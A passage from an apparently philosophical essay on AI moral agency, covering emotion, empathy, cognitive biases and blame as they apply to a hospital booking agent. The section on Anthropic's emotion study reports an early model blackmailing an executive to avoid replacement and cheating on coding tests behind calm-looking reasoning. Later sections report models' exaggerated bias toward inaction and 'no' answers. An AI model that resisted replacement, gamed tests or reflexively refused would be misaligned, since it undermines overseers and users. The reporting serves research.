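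This is fairly good evidence that emotion influences some moral judgments. But it doesn't show that the patients judged badly, since many philosophers would defend their answers. It is a separate dispute whether emotional intuitions about such cases are insights or biases. The patients could also still make most moral judgments, and nothing in the results suggests that they had stopped being moral agents.

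Missing emotion can't explain everything about these patients. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers *more* often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* therefore doubts that altered emotional responsiveness alone explains both this result and their responses to the moral dilemmas. It also notes that the game involves real money, whereas the dilemmas are hypothetical. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the damage weakens concern for others and makes frustration harder to control.

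Another deficit may matter more for responsibility. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of such patients, reports that they tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the intentions behind them. They therefore make unusual judgments about accidents and failed attempts to harm someone. A person who neglects intentions will often resent or thank the wrong people, and so have trouble holding others responsible. It is less clear that this prevents her from being responsible herself.

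The age at which the damage occurs also seems to matter. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike people whose damage occurred in adulthood, they reasoned poorly about moral and social questions. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that people may need emotion to learn morality, even if they can later make many moral judgments without it. A language model learns from the writing of people who learned morality with emotion. It might therefore acquire much of what emotion taught them without having had emotions itself, although it would depend on lessons from other people's lives.

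### Autism and reverence for reason

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett challenges the importance of empathy to morality by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Psychologists at the time commonly described both groups as lacking empathy, but many autistic people take morality very seriously. They may have to work out by explicit reasoning what someone else is feeling, and be upset to discover that they have hurt her. If autistic people do lack empathy, then a lack of empathy isn't enough to explain why psychopaths don't care about morality.

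Kennett concludes that the essential moral motive is a concern to do what one has reason to do. Following Kant, she calls this reverence for reason. She thinks psychopaths lack it, which would explain why they are careless with their own futures as well as with other people. An autistic person may have reverence for reason without sharing other people's feelings in the usual way.

One objection to Kennett's comparison is that it doesn't isolate reason from feeling, because "empathy" covers two capacities. Autistic people more often have difficulty with cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, while psychopaths have more difficulty with affective empathy, which is being moved by it. If so, ordinary sympathy may move an autistic person to help once he knows that someone is in pain. The sociologist Damian Milton has also questioned whether the difficulty with cognitive empathy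 lies only with autistic people, since others misread them as well.

Victoria McGeer objects that the people Kennett describes seem to act on a passion after all. She thinks many autistic people care intensely about order, and that this is why moral rules matter to them. Kant also gives feeling some role, since he describes reverence for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason itself produces.

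Given these objections, Kennett can support only the more modest conclusion that people can be moral agents without the usual sort of empathy. A theory that requires such empathy of machines would therefore exclude some human beings who are plainly responsible. This is a problem for Shoemaker's account, which makes accountability depend on empathy, though it allows that taking up another person's point of view can be enough. But autistic people are sentient, so their case doesn't show that a moral agent could feel nothing. If Kennett is right about what moves autistic people, a defender of the mind-based account would still have to explain why recognising a reason should need a feeling to back it up.

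### The appearance of emotion

Coeckelbergh takes a different approach in *Moral Appearances* (2010), which predates his work on explanation. He accepts that robots lack consciousness and feelings, and he doubts that anyone could ever establish that a robot had them. He warns that a robot that only followed moral rules would be dangerous because it would in some ways be like a psychopath. But he points out that people can't inspect one another's feelings either, and rely on faces, tones of voice and behaviour. Human morality therefore depends on appearances, and if a robot learned to produce the right ones, people could bring it into their moral lives as a "quasi-moral" agent.

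The woman can't see the surgeon's guilt directly, as he says, but she has reasons to trust the appearance of it. The surgeon goes pale, loses sleep and double-checks her next ten patients, and most of this would take effort to fake. People who react this way also usually do feel guilty. A language model can generate a moving apology in a second, whatever else is going on in it, because its training rewarded text that people liked. It could send the same apology to every patient and still keep postponing them.

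So his warning about psychopathic machines also applies to his own proposal. Some psychopaths are charming and can imitate remorse, which makes them more dangerous than people who are openly indifferent. A booking agent that printed only rules would not mislead anyone about how much it cared. The appearance of emotion is useful if it helps the woman predict what the agent will do next, and harmful otherwise. To find out which it is, researchers would need to look beyond the appearance.

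### Emotion concepts in a language model

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded the activity inside the network, and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion's stories. Similar emotions had similar patterns.

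A pattern of this kind might respond only to emotional words. To check, the researchers gave the model sets of messages that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says they have taken a certain dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active just before the model replied. Since only the number changed, the patterns must have depended on what the dose meant.

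The researchers also tested whether the patterns affect what the model does, using a technique called steering. If $h$ is the network's internal state at some point and $v$ is the pattern for an emotion, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the pattern and a negative one weakens it. The model then carries on from the altered state.

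The researchers offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64. Some were appealing, such as being trusted with something important, and others were repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated patterns for pleasant emotions. Strengthening one of these patterns while the model read about an activity made it prefer that activity more.

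In another test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" or moderately strengthening "anger" also made blackmail more common. Greatly strengthening "anger" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Anthropic says the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

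The model also received programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. As it failed repeatedly, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger, and it peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. In some runs with a stronger "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A model's text can therefore look calm even when a pattern that makes cheating more likely is highly active.

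#### Whether these are emotions

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says that its results don't show whether models feel anything or have subjective experiences. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust agrees that the patterns affect behaviour and don't just reflect which words often occur together. But she sees no evidence of feeling, and thinks a word other than "emotion" would probably be better, although good alternatives are hard to find. She compares the term to "memory". A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information, but nobody thinks it experiences remembering.

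Even if emotions don't require feeling, the patterns may not be emotions. On William James's theory, an emotion is the experience of changes in one's body, such as a racing heart, and a language model has no body. Véliz also thinks that sentience may need a body. Another reason for doubt is that the patterns come from stories about characters. When the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair quiet, the "desperate" pattern responded to the executive's desperation before it responded to the assistant's own situation. The model may instead have a concept of desperation that it uses to predict what a desperate character would do.

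Anthropic itself compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part. This comparison supports the doubt, since an actor who plays a jealous husband needn't be jealous of anyone. But nobody dies when the character strangles his wife on stage, whereas a command from the booking agent postpones a real patient's booking. If a pattern for desperation produced that command, it influenced a real decision, whether or not "acting" is the right word for it.

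The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us anything about emotions in biological brains. This separate doubt could be justified even if the patterns serve the same functions as emotions, because those functions might work differently in a model than in a brain.

#### Which jobs the patterns could do

The Tylenol experiment suggests that the patterns could do the first job, showing what matters. So does another example, in which the "angry" pattern became active as the model reasoned about a request to help exploit young, low-income users who spent heavily. Unlike a smoke alarm's, these responses aren't limited to a fixed list of dangers. In the booking case, researchers could check whether such a pattern becomes active when the file only hints at the woman's pain.

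Steering shows that the patterns can also move the model to act, but not that the model is then acting for a reason. A drug that makes a surgeon furious may change what she does without giving her any reason to do it. We still need a test that connects the patterns' response to danger with their effect on what the model does. Researchers could raise the dose in the Tylenol message while holding the "afraid" pattern at its original level, and see whether the advice still became more urgent. If it didn't, the pattern would be part of how the danger moves the model, which is close to what fear does in people.

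There is much less support for the third job. Anthropic found that the patterns are mostly local: they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting emotional state. They can track a character's feelings through a story and then return to the assistant's own situation. Guilt has to last longer, because a surgeon who felt guilty only while writing the apology would not have taken the woman's blame very seriously.

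A booking agent could perhaps make up for this with a record that reactivated the pattern whenever it considered a similar case. Researchers could then test whether the woman's complaint produced a pattern for guilt, whether weakening that pattern made the agent less likely to put things right, and whether the pattern responded less to unfounded complaints. They could also check whether the pattern was active when the agent apologised, which would be better evidence than the apology itself. If all this worked, the agent's guilt would do most of what the surgeon's guilt does for later patients. The woman would still not know whether the agent's guilt hurt, and if Shoemaker is right about her anger, she was partly asking for it to hurt.

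## Whether an agent without human cognitive biases is morally unlike us

Suppose a hospital's engineers notice that the booking agent tends to avoid moving patients, even when moving one would clearly save another's life. They would probably call this a bias and retrain the software to remove it. A human scheduler who did the same might say that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one, and many philosophers would agree with her. If the retraining works, the agent will judge such cases differently from her, whether or not it has feelings.

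This difference is the basis of another argument for exempting machines from responsibility:

1. Designers try to remove human cognitive biases from the machines they build.
2. Some of these biases shape how people weigh acts against omissions, people close to them against strangers, and bad intentions against bad luck.
3. So a machine without them would judge and act unlike people in ways that matter morally.
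4. So it would not be a moral agent.

Step 3 follows from the first two if the designers succeed, but it shows only that the machine would be different from us. The machine might still be a moral agent, and perhaps a better one than we are. Step 4 follows only if we add the premise that nothing so unlike people can be a moral agent.

The second step depends on what counts as a bias. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of rationality, so people who disagree about the standard may disagree about whether a tendency is a bias or a value. (The word doesn't mean discrimination against a group here, as it did with the hiring program.)

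### Omission bias and the vaccine

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme.

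If only the number of deaths matters, the government should tolerate up to 9 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children, because the disease would kill 10. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high. Another 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would not tolerate any deaths from the vaccine. A student who answered 3 was in effect accepting 10 deaths from the disease to avoid 4 from the vaccine.

In another version, the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The totals were the same, but 47% of students now accepted a risk of 9 in 10,000, and 68% accepted a higher risk than they had in the first version. Apparently they had objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 made almost no difference, so they weren't just trying to save money.

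Ritov and Baron think the distinction between acts and omissions makes sense in general, because people who do harm usually know more about it, intend it more and make more effort than people who fail to prevent it. But these differences disappear when someone knows the consequences of both options and must choose one, so they think the students were applying a good rule where it doesn't fit. To show this, they imagine a choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, with the victims chosen at random from the same population either way. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act.

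This is a strong argument for the vaccine, because nobody knows in advance which child will react badly. It is weaker when people do know who will be harmed. A surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs can't tell the visitor that it is in his interest. Nearly everyone thinks she must not kill him. The most natural explanation is the difference between killing and letting die, although some philosophers would appeal instead to the damage to trust in hospitals. The booking agent resembles the surgeon in this respect, because it knows which patient will bear the delay.

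It is also unclear what the students in the experiment objected to. The programme was compulsory, and some of them thought the government had no right to force a vaccine on anyone. Critics also say that vaccination is too complicated, and people's beliefs about it too fixed, for it to be a good test of a general bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated an experiment that used simpler stories. In one, John, a tennis player, knows that the house salad dressing will give his opponent a stomach ache. Some of the 313 participants read that John recommended the dressing, and others that he kept quiet while his opponent ordered it. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could adjust one rating to fit the other.

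Participants judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions by nearly half a standard deviation. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the act version would give the harsher rating about 63% of the time. But participants also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more and done more to cause it. So some of the effect may come from how participants judged intentions rather than from a view that omissions matter less. They seem to have misjudged John's intentions, since he hopes for the stomach ache in both versions.

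For software, it may not even be clear which option is the omission. If the booking agent edits the previous day's list, it keeps the woman's slot by doing nothing. If it builds a new list every night, it acts no matter which patient it puts first. Engineers might choose one design because it runs faster, and it would be odd if that choice affected how wrong it was to postpone her.

### Partiality, identifiable victims, luck and the status quo

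Partiality to one's own family looks like an error only from a strictly impartial standpoint. A father who buys his daughter a birthday present could have given the money to a charity that saves strangers' lives, but few people think he is making a mistake. A hospital scheduler who moves his own mother up the list, however, is acting corruptly and wrongs everyone she overtakes. Partiality is therefore a defensible value in some roles and a fault in others, and the booking agent has only the scheduler's role.

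The identifiable-victim effect is harder to defend. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave about twice as much to help one named, hungry girl as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. This looks like an error, since the millions include many girls like her. However, when the researchers explained the effect, people gave less to the girl and no more to the others. An engineer who removed the effect from a machine might likewise make it respond less to identified people and no more to everyone else. The booking agent should respond to the man with appendicitis as strongly as if it had met him, and not treat the woman as a statistic too.

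Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse if the patient died, even when the doctor had known the same odds in both cases. This is plainly a mistake as a judgment of the doctor's competence. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) cites evidence that distracted adults judge more by outcomes and less by intentions, as young children do, which suggests that judging by outcomes is partly a shortcut.

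But blame seems to depend on outcomes even when people have plenty of time to think. If two men drive home equally drunk, and a child runs in front of only one of them, most people blame that driver more. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this *moral luck* and doubted that reasoning alone could rid us of it. Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell him that he wasn't to blame, but we would think there was something wrong with him if he accepted this at once and felt no different from a bystander. A booking agent with no outcome bias would treat postponing the woman's appointment exactly as it treats a hundred similar postponements that hurt nobody. People disagree about whether this would make the agent more rational than the lorry driver or leave out part of what it is to have harmed someone.

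Status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists, is usually an error, but people sometimes have good reasons to keep things as they are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to tell the difference. Suppose someone says that a hospital would be wrong to reserve more operating theatre time for emergencies. We ask whether it should reserve less. If she rejects that too, she should explain why the present amount is best. She might have a good reason, such as that patients have arranged time off work around the current schedule. Some apparent status quo bias may be omission bias, a preference for not acting. When Ritov and Baron described cases in which someone had to act to keep things as they were, people's answers depended on whether the person acted rather than on whether things stayed the same.

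### The case for removing them

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This imaginary observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, has no personal stake and no feelings such as jealousy or love for a particular person, and judges consistently. If Firth is right, a machine without partiality or inconsistency would differ from us by being closer to the standard we ought to judge by. But Firth also said that the ideal observer is normal in other respects, so his theory doesn't justify removing every human tendency that people call a bias.

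Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a practical version in 2018, the artificial moral advisor. It would collect the relevant facts and apply the user's own values to them, more quickly and consistently than she could. If she cares more about her family than about strangers, the advisor would keep that preference, but it might point out that she has ignored her own views about the environment. This suggests sorting biases by whether the person would give them up once she saw them clearly. The students might give up their reluctance to vaccinate, but the father won't stop favouring his daughter. The test isn't enough by itself, because some people would happily keep their prejudices.

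Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have tried to show that some moral intuitions deserve no weight, whoever endorses them. In the *footbridge dilemma*, someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by dropping a large man in front of it. Greene and his colleagues found that about twice as many people approve of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch as approve of pushing him. Singer attributes this difference to evolution. Our ancestors could harm one another only at close range, so we evolved a strong reaction against that kind of violence. He thinks this history gives us no reason to believe that pushing is worse.

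The psychology may explain the reaction, but it can't show that the difference between pushing and using a switch is morally irrelevant. Selim Berker objected in 2009 that Greene and Singer need a moral judgment to show this, and that this judgment also rests on intuition. Our concern about other people's suffering presumably has an evolutionary history too, and Singer doesn't want to discard that concern.

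Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out another difficulty. In standard dilemmas, the option that follows the moral rule is also the option of doing nothing. Someone who refuses to push the man might be obeying a rule against killing or might just prefer not to act. An engineer who trained a machine until it stopped refusing could therefore remove its respect for the rule along with its omission bias.

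The strongest case for removing biases is narrower than Greene and Singer's. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* compares biases that stop people from doing the most good to biases that stop them from making the most money. If a scheduler wants to save as many patients as she can and a bias leads her to save fewer, she has failed by her own standard. We can see that without settling whether pushing is worse than pulling a lever.

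### The case for keeping some of them

Williams thought impartial theories are wrong about even the partiality they permit. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might say he may save her because morality allows husbands to favour their wives in such situations. Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would need only the thought that it was her.

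An agent designed to check every attachment against an impartial standard would always have that extra thought, even if it ended up saving the right person. This is a real moral difference, and it is a much stronger reason to reject such an agent as a husband than as a scheduler.

Another defence of biases is based on the limits of human minds. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple shortcuts often work well in the environments they suit, and look like errors mainly when psychologists test them elsewhere. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a related approach, resource-rational analysis, which evaluates a strategy by weighing how well it performs against the time and thought it takes. For example, a scheduler with forty patients has too many possible orders to consider them all.

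Computers have more time and memory, so one might expect them not to need shortcuts. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, argue that they often do, and propose building human-like biases into learning systems on purpose. Their main reason is statistical. When a system learns from a limited sample, its expected squared error on a new case is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

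Here bias is how far the predictions miss on average, variance is how much they change from one training sample to another, and noise is the variation nobody could predict. In an invented example, the hospital wants to predict how long operations will take. A crude rule has a bias of 10 minutes, and its predictions vary by 5 minutes between samples. A complicated model has a bias of only 2 minutes, but its predictions vary by 15. Leaving out the noise, the rule's average squared error is $10^2 + 5^2 = 125$ and the model's is $2^2 + 15^2 = 229$, so the more biased method predicts better.

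Simple methods can do better than complex ones in practice too. Fabi and Hagendorff cite a comparison of 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 datasets in which this happened. They also report that a rule relying on the most recent figures predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. They don't claim that shortcuts are always better. Complex methods win in chess, where the rules never change and data is plentiful.

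These results support shortcuts for prediction, where we can check how often the shortcut is right, but we can't check in the same way whether omission bias produces the right moral answer. Fabi and Hagendorff describe a network that classified X-rays using a metal marker specific to one hospital, and they suggest that this was a reasonable strategy as long as it was only given that hospital's scans. A booking agent might similarly learn that patients from a poor district miss more appointments and always postpone theirs first, which would be unfair even if the prediction was accurate. Fabi and Hagendorff's example of the ultimatum game is closer to morality, because players who turn down unfair offers at their own expense may discourage unfairness in their group.

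In 2018, Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed giving machines human-like weaknesses for a different reason: to help people keep control of them. They suggested restricting a powerful system's computing power and memory, and giving it some human biases. This might make the system safer, but it could still lack our values.

*Bounded Morality* explains why no agent can do entirely without shortcuts. Kanwal and colleagues measure the *breadth* of a moral judgment as the number of parties an agent distinguishes plus the number of interactions between them, and its *depth* as the number of steps ahead the agent considers. If forty patients all compete with one another for theatre time, the breadth is 40 + 780 = 820. If the agent sorts them into four groups by urgency and considers only the competition between groups, the breadth falls to 4 + 6 = 10, which leaves much more capacity for looking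 ahead. But the agent then has to treat everyone in a group alike, so it can no longer consider that the hospital itself cancelled the woman's scan.

A machine with more capacity than a person could keep all forty patients separate, but forty thousand might be too many even for it. It would then need its own shortcuts, which might differ from ours. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't simply copy human judgments, because that would copy human limits too. They say they are not defending any particular moral values, but their ideal adds up how well things go for everyone over time. Unless that sum distinguishes killing from letting die, an agent that cares about the distinction will seem to fall short of the ideal. So we can learn from the theory that limited agents need shortcuts, but not whether omission bias is one of them.

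### Whether language models lack these biases

The argument also assumes that machines will lack human biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This suggests that the models weren't merely obeying rules, as someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge might be.

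The difference was also large when the question was whether to help other people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that they hated but that helped many people.

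The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. Cheung and colleagues tested this with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and then with everyday stories based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In these stories, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

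To find the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text did not show them, and neither did a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. The version further trained as a chatbot showed both strongly. Designers may want to remove human biases, but in this case training a model to behave well seems to have introduced one, along with a tendency to say "no" that people don't share. The comparison covered only one family of models, and the cause may differ in others.

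In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can kill it painlessly. The friend is either waiting for you to ask or about to do it unless you stop him. A model that recommends doing nothing in both cases lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so its answers seem to depend more on avoiding action than on what happens to the deer. Depending on the model, this happened in 6.3% to 55% of pairs. In three model families, the larger model did it less often than the smaller one, with the rate falling from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama.

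These results are less clear than they look because of how the questions were worded:

| Question | What "no" means | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Doing nothing | The deer goes on suffering |
| Will you stop your friend from killing it? | Doing nothing | The deer dies |
| Do you leave the call to help your roommate? | Carrying on | Your roommate gets no help |
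| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Leaving the call | Your roommate gets help |

In both questions about the deer, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that answered "no" to everything would appear to have an omission bias in every pair. The two questions about the call don't have this problem, because "no" means carrying on in one and leaving in the other. Some of what Lee and colleagues measured may be the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

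Lee and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and they chose dilemmas on which models playing different kinds of moral philosopher had disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full set, so the figures describe unusually difficult cases. The average rate fell when the models were asked to state a moral principle before answering. It rose when they were asked to answer first and then argue against their answer, perhaps because they defended an early preference for doing nothing.

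A low rate of omission bias doesn't guarantee good judgment. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it recommended *acting* in both halves of a pair 22.7% of the time, more than any other model, which is as inconsistent as omission bias. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general claim in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

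In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) found less sign of a preference for inaction. They tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge when they had to answer yes or no. But when they rated options from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), they usually gave doing nothing a 1 or a 2, as most people did. Claude Sonnet was more lenient in a few cases. For example, it gave doing nothing a 4 when that meant rebels would kill a company's staff.

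This doesn't directly contradict Cheung and colleagues, because a model can rate inaction harshly and still recommend it when asked what to do. The evidence is also weaker, since it seems to rest on one answer from each model to each question. Later versions of ChatGPT and Claude made the same choices as the earlier ones 82.4% and 70.6% of the time, respectively.

In one scenario about partiality, a hospital director can save his son only by moving him to another hospital, where the son might infect nurses who could die because of their medical conditions. Almost half of the people (47%) would have moved him, but both models opposed it. In another scenario, both models would take the son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as would just over half of the people. This is some evidence that these models are less partial than people, but two scenarios are too few to tell how much less.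 It would fit Sauter and Schirmer's finding that people's judgments shifted most when the story involved someone close to them, while most models' judgments didn't.

Two other reports suggest that models' judgments are far from free of bias. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in which models giving clinical advice showed human-like biases, in many cases more strongly than practising doctors did. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral answers. A booking agent built on such a model might therefore differ from the human scheduler in having additional biases rather than none. Even where the two agreed about a patient, their reasons might differ, as Machidon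 and colleagues found.

### A different moral agent or none

Even if engineers built an agent without omission bias, partiality or any of the other tendencies, it would not follow that the agent couldn't be responsible. About one in eleven of Ritov and Baron's students accepted the vaccine at a risk of 9 in 10,000 or more, and nobody would deny that those students were moral agents. Some people give most of their income to strangers and treat their own children as having no special claim on it. A daughter who resents her mother for this is treating her as responsible, and would be confused if she also thought that her mother's impartiality exempted her from blame.

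A large enough difference in *what* an agent judges could matter. An agent that gave equal weight to harming and failing to help could still recognise moral reasons in the regular pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Their theory excludes a scheduler that aims only to keep theatres full, but because it recognises no moral reasons, not because it is unlike us.

Williams might offer more support for the final step. He thought that a life without deep attachments would contain too little to give a person any reason to go on living it or to care about impartial morality. If this is true of all agents, not just humans, nothing could be a moral agent unless something mattered to it. Véliz would agree, for different reasons. But an agent could have attachments without our biases. A booking agent could be committed to its patients' welfare without preferring the ones whose faces it had seen.

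Unfamiliar judgments could still make it harder to blame agents correctly. Suppose a human scheduler postpones the woman for the third time. Most people find it hard to keep disappointing the same person, so she might reasonably infer that he has stopped caring about her. The same inference could be wrong about an artificial agent that gives her earlier disappointments no special weight and postponed her each time only because someone else needed the theatre more. She would then resent the agent for contempt it didn't have. People make similar mistakes about colleagues from other cultures, and usually learn to correct them.

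The booking agent might help with this, because a language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people react to things. It could predict that a third postponement would look like contempt and explain itself, even if it didn't regard the number of postponements as important. The hospital could also tell it in advance not to postpone anyone three times. It would then know what people expected of it, and the woman could fairly complain if it ignored the rule, provided it met the other conditions for responsibility. People may also expect different things of machines, since they don't always want a machine to choose as a person would.

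The tendency to answer "no" is a more serious problem than any of these differences in values. Suppose the booking agent answers "no" both when the woman asks whether it should have postponed her and when she asks whether it should have kept her slot. Her wording has determined the answers, and neither tells her what the agent counted in favour of the postponement. She hasn't discovered an unfamiliar moral view that she could learn to understand or dispute.

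## Blaming and punishing machines, and who answers for them

Even if the booking agent's answers depend on how the woman words her question, she may still be angry with it. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson gave the most influential account of when such anger makes sense. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) points out that reactive attitudes such as resentment respond to indifference as well as to good or ill will. The woman's resentment therefore makes sense if the booking agent was indifferent to her in the way a surgeon could be, but not if, like a storm, it had no will at all.

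### Resentment and management

For Strawson, to be responsible is to be a fit target of attitudes like these. He contrasted them with the *objective attitude*, which means seeing someone as a person to manage, treat or train. A nurse takes this attitude toward a delirious patient who hits her. She may fear or pity him, but she doesn't resent him, and she calls for help instead of arguing. People can also take the objective attitude toward normal adults for a while, as when a receptionist stops arguing with a furious visitor and works out how to calm him down. Strawson doubted that anyone could take it toward everyone all the time.

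He also thought determinism gives nobody a reason to try to stop resenting others. People stop resenting someone when he has an excuse or an exemption, and determinism doesn't imply that everyone has one. By the same reasoning, the woman doesn't have to excuse the booking agent just because its program determined what it did.

The engineers who monitor and retrain the agent are already taking the objective attitude to it. Whether reactive attitudes such as resentment are also fitting depends on what makes something a fitting target, and Strawson isn't clear about this. If people's practices determine what is fitting, machines will become responsible once enough people sincerely resent them. If the practices have to match something about the target, everyone could resent machines and be mistaken. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* mentions a reading of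 Strawson on which nobody can criticise the whole practice using ideas that the practice itself supplies. Even on that reading, people can criticise part of the practice. For example, medieval courts tried and executed pigs for killing children, and hardly anyone now thinks that this made the pigs responsible.

### Extending the practice to machines

In *Virtual Moral Agency, Virtual Moral Responsibility* (2009), an earlier version of his view about the appearance of emotion, Mark Coeckelbergh came close to saying that a machine is responsible if people treat it as responsible. According to Gogoshin, he calls responsibility "virtual" even between human beings, since it too depends on appearances. People already treat some animals as having a will, and he thinks they should treat robots the same way if the robots appear and perform in the right way.

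But manufacturers control how a robot appears. A hospital could give the booking agent a name and an apologetic voice so that patients complain to it instead of to the managers. If appearance were enough for responsibility, the hospital could make the software responsible by changing its voice.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard relies less on appearance and applies Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility to machines one at a time. Accountability is the hardest to extend because it depends on regard for others. However, Tigard points out that people often hold someone to account because they want him to do better, not because they think he deserves to suffer, and that they can demand improvement from a machine too.

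This is sensible, but such a demand may no longer be a form of blame. When the woman tells the hospital to make its software do better, she may be asking for maintenance. Strawson listed training among the things people do when they take the objective attitude. If holding a machine to account just means training it, his account gives no reason to call the machine responsible.

Gogoshin replies that much of what people do to one another is training. In her example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, which makes him less likely to do it again. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even without the resentment, for instance if the friend had never found out why he didn't come. So blame gives the man an extra reason to keep his next promise, which is to avoid being resented, and he may keep it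 for that reason alone. Gogoshin describes this as people "programming one another".

She also thinks people can't tell whether the programming has produced anything deeper. They rarely ask someone who behaves well why she did it, and they praise a man who is helpful only because others are watching. She concludes that the practice detects and produces only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms. Acting *for* moral reasons requires what she calls moral autonomy, a higher level that many adults may never reach. A robot that reliably followed the norms of its role would therefore be responsible, and a member of the moral community as far as membership depends on responsibility. It wouldn't need to feel any sting, since engineers could produce the behaviour in other ways. Nor would it automatically have the rights that people have because they are sentient.

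### Intention and remorse

If the friend learned that the man missed the move because he was taking his child to hospital, the resentment would probably disappear, even though the man had still broken his promise and left his friend with the boxes. The resentment seems to have been a response to the selfish motive, which is part of the story as Gogoshin tells it.

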